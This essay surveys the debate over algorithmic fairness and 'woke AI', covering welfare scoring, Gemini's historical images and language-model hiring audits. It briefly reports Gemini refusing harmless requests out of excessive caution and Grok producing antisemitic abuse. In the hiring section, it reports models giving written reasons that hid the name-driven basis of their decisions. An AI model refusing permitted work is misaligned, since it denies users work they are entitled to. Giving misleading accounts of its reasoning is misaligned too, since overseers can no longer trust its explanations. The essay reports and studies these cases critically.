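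In Los Angeles, Eubanks looked at a system introduced in 2013 to match homeless people with housing. It scores each applicant's vulnerability from 1 to 17 and gives the most vulnerable priority. Before that, people had to work through separate waiting lists with "patience, fortitude, and luck", as American Scientist's *High-Tech Homelessness* puts it, and Eubanks accepts that the new system is better. But she objects that scoring people does not create homes. The county had about 58,000 homeless people in 2017 and far too few places for them, so most applicants answered intrusive questions, including some about drug activity and mental health crises, and got nothing in return. They also had no way of knowing who would see their answers.

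The third case comes closest to the health-spending study. Since August 2016, staff who answer the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score to help decide which reports to investigate. Abuse is hard to observe directly, so the original program predicted further calls to the hotline and placement in foster care as proxies. Both partly reflect what neighbours and officials do. In a public reply to the county, Eubanks (2018) also objected that the data behind the score covered families who used public services but not those who paid privately for similar help. An official had told her, "We definitely oversample the poor", while maintaining that the data could still protect children.

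Eubanks cites the county's own statement that using public services raised the scores of 55% of families, and that staff dismissed 30% of the cases the program had put in the highest-risk group. She read the second figure as a sign of an unacceptable error rate. It may be one, but staff can also be wrong to dismiss a case. Hotline workers told Eubanks that they worried more about the system missing children in danger.

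Later evaluations were mixed. In an impact evaluation that the county commissioned, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) found that staff using the tool identified somewhat more of the children who needed help, and that the gap in case-opening rates between Black and white children had narrowed. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) were more critical in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated that if the county had followed the score alone, the share of reports it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children. The staff's own decisions reduced the difference to 9 points. The favourable results may therefore be partly due to staff overruling the program.

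### Whether the focus is race or poverty

Eiermann (2024) compared child-welfare outcomes before and after American counties adopted tools of this kind. Confirmed maltreatment fell among Black and Hispanic children and did not change significantly among white children, which counts against the claim that the tools expose minorities to more intervention. But it rose among children the tools would rate as high risk, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The rise was therefore more closely associated with income than with race, though it could mean either that officials found more real abuse or that they looked harder at poor families.

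Eubanks's book focuses on poor people, which doesn't fit a critic's picture of fairness research as a project about race. Her reply to Allegheny County refers to "poor and working-class families" and never mentions race. One of the main families in her Indiana chapter, the Stipeses, is white. Their daughter Sophie was six when the state wrote to say that it would stop the Medicaid benefits that kept her alive, a case that Russell-Prywata (2018), in *Book Review*, also singles out. But Indiana's experiment disproportionately pushed African Americans off cash welfare, according to a review of the book in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. Eubanks's account can explain both facts, because a system aimed at poor people will harm poor white families and will also fall more heavily on any group with more poor people in it.

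### Whether the bias is in the data, the algorithm or society

Computer scientists have argued about where such bias comes from. In June 2020, people were sharing an image of a white man that a photo-sharpening program had produced from a blurred picture of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru answered that the harms of machine learning cannot be reduced to biased datasets.

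The philosopher Catherine Stinson used the exchange to separate the question of where bias arises in a system from the question of who is responsible for it. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives alphabetical order as an example. In 2020, school boards around Toronto assigned pupils to online classes by surname and ran short of teachers before they reached the end of the alphabet. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The harm came from using alphabetical order to allocate scarce teachers. LeCun's remedy of better data would not have prevented it, because the list of names was accurate and the sorting worked.

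By this reasoning, the hospital program failed because it was built to predict the wrong thing. Its spending records were correct, and more of them would only have made it better at predicting spending. LeCun's explanation fits the photograph program and much of what went wrong in the systems *Gender Shades* tested, but it doesn't fit Indiana, where the state's priorities caused most of the harm.

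Tracing a bias to society does not excuse the developer. Noble made this point after a widely shared video showed that a search for "three black teenagers" returned police mugshots, while the same search for white teenagers returned wholesome pictures. Google called the results an anomaly beyond its control. Noble replied, as she recalled in Time, "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?" Stinson's distinction supports her up to a point, since a company that did not cause an inequality can still be negligent if it should have foreseen that its product would pass it on.

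### Repairing systems or changing institutions

The defenders of fairness research disagree about what to do next. Buolamwini and Gebru asked developers to test on balanced sets of faces and report errors for each subgroup, to help shrink the gaps. Benjamin thinks such work is too narrow to be the main strategy. She warned against adjusting individual technologies to make them "a little more fair" at a civil-rights conference in May 2026 (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*), though she said she did not want to minimise fights over particular technologies. She compared the present approach to releasing drugs first and looking for the harm afterwards, and asked for much stronger protections before a product reaches the public.

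Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs a civil-rights centre on technology, gave a counterexample on the same stage. Appraisers have long undervalued homes in Black neighbourhoods, and she said that some AI tools now undervalue them less. If she is right, a repaired system can be better than the people it replaces, and waiting for institutions to change would cost homeowners money. The hospital study also supports her side, because changing one target removed most of the measured gap. But neither repair addresses the underlying cause. Correcting the hospital's score will get more Black patients into a care programme, but it won't make it easier for them to see a doctor. Benjamin's alternatives use technology to scrutinise more powerful people, as in a mapping project that helps tenants' advocates find landlords who break the law.

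Eubanks stands somewhere between these positions. She told NPR that automated public services are not inherently worse than commercial ones such as Uber. But she wants the country to guarantee everyone a basic standard of living, so that there is less need to decide who deserves help.

Tang, London and colleagues argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2026, first posted in 2025) that audits should compare people by their social conditions as well as by race or sex. They define a social determinant as a condition of a place or institution that everyone there shares and that policy helps to shape, such as school funding. An intersectional audit would put all Black women in California in one group, but Tang and colleagues found that the median Black woman there earned $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas and $18,800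 in the most deprived.

The same method reveals disadvantage among people whom fairness research has seldom studied. In one American hospital network, white women in poor areas had their first breast-cancer screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas, although the network gave both groups the same advice. Tang and colleagues also modelled a college that reserves places by race. In their model, a poor applicant from the majority can face stiffer competition than a rich applicant from a minority, and this becomes more likely as the gap between rich and poor areas narrows.

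That result partly supports critics of racial preferences, though Tang and colleagues reject the conclusion that institutions should ignore race. Their model also assumes that applicants from the same area are equally well prepared whatever their race, which leaves out discrimination within a school. An audit by neighbourhood alone would also have missed the errors that *Gender Shades* reported, because where a woman lives does not affect how a face-analysis program classifies her face.

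## The replies to "woke AI" and the points of real disagreement

Some of the scholars' recent arguments are relevant to the charge of "woke AI", even where they were not answering it. In 2025 a host of My Robot Teacher asked Noble about the common idea that bias is always bad. She replied that if she could rewrite parts of *Algorithms of Oppression*, she would say more clearly that nobody can remove bias from technology, because people make it and their judgements depend on where and how they live. She is more interested in asking "what are we biased toward?" Designers can steer a system towards civil rights and fairness, or let it perpetuate old prejudices.

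In August 2026, Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* that the internet, from which AI learns, "represents hegemonic views", meaning the views of groups that already dominate. She described Wikipedia as overwhelmingly Western and male. If she is right, a model that reproduces its training text favours those groups' views before anyone adjusts it. But companies do adjust their models, so her claim describes the training data better than the finished models.

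Several years ago, Google approached the sociologist Ellis Monk to help make its AI products more inclusive, and it later adopted a scale of ten skin tones that he developed. The Star reported that he was among the experts worried by the change of mood in Washington. Work like his is the easiest part of the fairness agenda to defend, because a camera that shows dark skin properly takes nothing away from people with light skin.

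Advocacy groups have answered Trump's July 2025 order more directly. Montoya-Boyer said in a statement for The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, that "there is no such thing as woke AI," only AI that discriminates and AI that works for people. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that biased models are less accurate. In one of its examples, more than 90% of AI-generated pictures of judges showed men, although 34% of real judges are women.

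EFF's argument is strong when a system is inaccurate, but weaker when a system accurately reflects an unequal world, as the hospital program did when it predicted spending correctly. Davis Canty (2025) addressed this harder case in *The False Neutrality of Trump's 'Woke-Free' AI Plan*, written for the Joint Center, a think tank concerned with Black communities. She wrote that an algorithm told to ignore race and gender "silently reproduces existing patterns of discrimination". The hospital program, which did not use race, supports her claim, but the evidence from tests of hiring software is more mixed.

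### Gemini's historical images

Critics' favourite example is Google's Gemini. In February 2024 Google let users create pictures of people with the chatbot, then paused the feature about three weeks later. Gemini had drawn Nazi soldiers as Black or Asian, in addition to the popes and Vikings that Trump's order later cited. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) admitted that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that the model had also grown "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests.

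Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, could understand why Google would vary the people in imagined scenes, but he compared the changes to real history with the falsified records in George Orwell's *1984*. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that other critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

Critics had some reason to suspect a wider slant, because Gemini's written answers seemed to lean the same way as its images. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), a New York Times opinion column, reported that Gemini refused to draw groups that users specified as white but drew other races, and that it would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. In a Free Press article that Mind Matters (2024) excerpted, a former Google researcher said the model reflected "a series of decisions that humans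 have made".

Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical-AI team with Gebru until the company fired them both, argued in Time that Google had applied fairness methods badly, and she blamed its "inexpert strategy." A competent team would presumably have foreseen requests for historical pictures and handled them differently from a request for, say, a doctor. *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* (Stewart Gloster, 2025) called such failures bugs that developers can fix and also blamed Google, for rushing to market. *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'* (Salvaggio, 2025) blamed poor testing but added that Google was correcting a real problem, since image models without correction often fail to show anyone who isn't white.

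Mitchell's reply explains the historical pictures well. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier does nothing for Black people, and a simple check would have caught the error. It is less convincing on the refusals to draw white people, because careless engineering alone would not skew the errors against one group. Google's staff had probably worried more about some kinds of offence than others. Discussing search engines in the 2025 interview, Noble said that nobody in Silicon Valley checked how products misrepresented women of colour because nobody there thought of them, and a critic can say the same about Gemini and white users.

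Defenders also risk putting fairness methods beyond criticism if they count every success in the methods' favour and every failure as misuse. Mitchell's defence is most convincing where researchers can name a step they had recommended and Google skipped. Even so, the failure of one image tool is no evidence against audits such as *Gender Shades*, which examined other systems.

### Whether bias in hiring runs one way

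Hiring tests provide better evidence about the direction of bias, because researchers can give a model the same résumé under different names. Economists developed the method to study discrimination by human employers. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, applied it to models that match texts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied it to chatbots and similar models, as did Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, a study first circulated in 2025. The widest comparison across generations of models comes from Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

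| Test | What the models did | Whom they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three models ranked résumés by similarity to job descriptions in nine occupations | White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%; men in 51.9% and women in 11.1% |
| Karvonen and Marks | Models decided whether to interview an applicant to a named company | Black over white applicants and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points |
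| Rozado | 22 models chose between a man's and a woman's résumé in 70 occupations | Women in 56.9% of choices |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models answered yes or no to a phone interview, for 24,024 pairs of applicants | The one model from 2023 favoured white names by 2.1 points; the 13 later ones showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points |

The kind of model explains part of the difference. Wilson and Caliskan's models turn each document into a long list of numbers and measure how close two lists are, so adding a name to a résumé shifts its score slightly. According to Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025), the researchers said society's general biases showed through partly because they had not trained the models further for hiring. Black men did worst, with the models favouring white men over them in all 27 comparisons.

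That result depends heavily on the names chosen. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of text. When they used equally common names instead, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original gap was therefore probably a penalty for unfamiliar names. That penalty could still hurt Black applicants if their names are rarer in the text that models learn from, because a name's familiarity would then act as a proxy for race.

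Chatbots, which receive further training in how to behave, seem to react to race and sex differently. In a plain test, Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias. When they added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, three leading commercial chatbots favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. All these tests included an instruction not to discriminate, so they do not show how the models would behave without one. An employer would not have noticed the bias from the models' written reasons, which never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés where changing the name had changed one model's decision.

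The results also depend on how the task is worded. When Rozado asked models to score each résumé separately, the difference between men and women was negligible. Models preferred women when they had to choose between two similar candidates, but they had a stronger preference for the candidate listed first, whom they chose 63.5% of the time. They also chose women more often in occupations that employ more women, so old stereotypes may have persisted alongside the general preference. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that older models were more likely to hire women, but most of them recommended lower pay for women than for men with the same résumé. The direction of the bias therefore depended on whether the models were asked about hiring or pay.

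Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' training methods first pushed models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and later towards equal treatment. OpenAI's models fit that account. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names and men, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. But the evidence for the first stage comes from a single model, and nobody outside the companies can check what changed in the training. For comparison, a large field experiment found that American employers favoured white names by 1.6 points.

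Current models can still disadvantage Black people in other tasks. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six downloadable models played job-seekers and rated adverts. They scored adverts with subtly exclusionary wording lowest when playing Black applicants, at about 6.8 out of 10. A job-matching assistant that worked this way could steer Black users away from some employers.

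The defenders' claim that harm follows existing inequality is thus a reasonable first guess about a system that learns from unadjusted text or records, but a poor guide to a chatbot that a company has trained to avoid offence. The critics' opposite assumption would be just as unreliable, since it fails for text-matching models and for GPT-3.5-turbo. The method can detect discrimination in either direction. Researchers used it to look for discrimination against Black applicants, and later researchers used it to find discrimination against white applicants. None of the four tests in the table examined a commercial screening product, though such products now face lawsuits. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

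### Whether "no system is neutral" justifies an aim

Noble's claim that no technology is unbiased is hard to dispute for a tool such as an image generator. Someone has to decide what it draws when a user asks for a judge. The generator could match the real share of women among judges, show equal numbers of women and men, or repeat whatever was in its training pictures, and each choice needs a reason. Salvaggio concludes that the demand in Trump's order for models free of ideology is impossible to meet.

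But if every system must lean some way, it does not follow that it should lean in any particular direction. A complete argument for the fairness agenda would need four steps:

1. Every AI system reflects somebody's values.
2. Developers therefore have to choose which values to build in.
3. They ought to choose values that reduce the disadvantage of groups held back by past injustice.
4. So they should build systems that reduce that disadvantage.

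Steps 1 and 2 describe how technology works. Step 3 is a moral premise, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone who replaced it with "they ought to treat every applicant identically" would reach a different conclusion from the same facts. Elon Musk's company chose yet another set of values when it instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok later called itself "MechaHitler" and produced antisemitic abuse, which Salvaggio attributes to instructions of this kind.

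Noble does offer a moral premise, that civil rights, human rights and justice are worth leaning towards. Few critics would reject those aims, and supporters of the equal-treatment view also appeal to civil rights, so the dispute is still about what those rights require.

Some AI systems are more slanted than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. GPT-5.4-mini treated Black and white names on identical résumés almost alike, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Noble's supporters could rightly answer that somebody chose that measure, and that the test cannot detect unfairness in how people got their qualifications. A system can be neutral by a stated measure, but choosing the measure requires a moral judgement. Trump's order also reflects such a judgement when it lists systemic racism among the ideas that distort AI, because the dispute is partly about whether systemic racism exists and how much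 it explains.

### Whether fairness should take account of group

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose asking whether a piece of evidence would still predict the outcome in a world like ours but without its injustice. This test considers why a prediction works, not the race of the person it concerns. Suppose one program sends police to neighbourhoods where crime was high in the past, and another sends them wherever evenly spaced cameras have just recorded a crime. Both may send more officers to minority neighbourhoods. The past crime figures fail the test because they predict future crime partly as a result of segregation and lack of investment, which concentrated poverty in certain places. The camera footage passes because a camera would record a crime in any society.

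Loi and colleagues would keep evidence that fails, but they advise more caution in using it to punish people and see extra reason to use it to help them. For example, poor patients may benefit less from a drug because they struggle to attend follow-up appointments. A hospital should not deny them the drug for that reason, but it could use the same prediction to offer them transport. If diabetes makes the drug less effective in the body, the hospital may take that into account, even where injustice has made diabetes more common.

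This test is less demanding than the anti-subordination view. In the example of the two towns, a mathematics score would still show who knew calculus if both towns had good schools, so the pass mark would be acceptable under this test even though unequal schooling caused the gap. To apply the test, people must also agree on what counts as an injustice and imagine a world without it. Police patrols are a hard case because they may subject residents to needless stops and also protect them from crime.

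Americans generally prefer equal treatment, but they are divided over corrective algorithms, which deliberately favour groups that have suffered discrimination. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in the United States, one about job interviews and one about bail. Participants read about either an algorithm that treated everyone equally, a corrective one, or one that favoured historically privileged groups. The equal-treatment algorithm got the best average ratings in both experiments. The corrective one came second for job interviews, but for bail it did no better than the one that favoured the privileged.

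On hiring, liberals rated the corrective algorithm about as highly as the equal one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. On bail, the clearer division was between white participants and everyone else. Telling people about past injustice made no significant difference. Lima and colleagues think that people disagree about corrective algorithms partly because they disagree about who, if anyone, is marginalised. The participants came from an online panel and read about unnamed groups, so they might judge a real program differently. Their ratings also don't determine what is fair. Lima and colleagues believe it would probably be illegal for employers in the United States to use a corrective algorithm like the one they described.

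The defenders' best answer to the objection that fairness work harms advantaged groups is to point to corrections that take away nothing people had a good claim to. Face-analysis programs became more accurate for darker-skinned women without becoming less accurate for lighter-skinned men. The hospital's care programme had limited places, so choosing patients by illness would have taken places from some white patients. But those patients had ranked ahead of sicker people only because the software measured spending.

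Critics can accept both examples and still object to preferences in hiring. If a chatbot picks a woman over a man with an equally good résumé because of her name, he loses the interview because of his sex, and the advantages men have as a group don't make up for that. He may also be poorer than she is. In the Manhattan Institute report *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado treats this as a question of balancing fairness to individuals against fairness across groups. A supporter of the anti-subordination view could reply that the same bias does more damage to Black applicants, because it adds to earlier losses in schooling, housing and wealth. That is a good reason to look for bias against Black applicants first, but not to ignore bias against white or male applicants, especially when no employer chose it.

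Even a remedy that makes decisions ignore race and sex requires information about race and sex. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's internal activity for Black and white applicants, and for men and women, to find the patterns that differed. They then set those patterns to a midpoint while the model made its decisions, which cut the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points. Supporters of equal treatment should welcome the result, since race and sex had much less influence on who got an interview. But the researchers had to label examples by race and sex and compare the results for each group. An employer that refused to do this could not tell whether its software favoured anyone.
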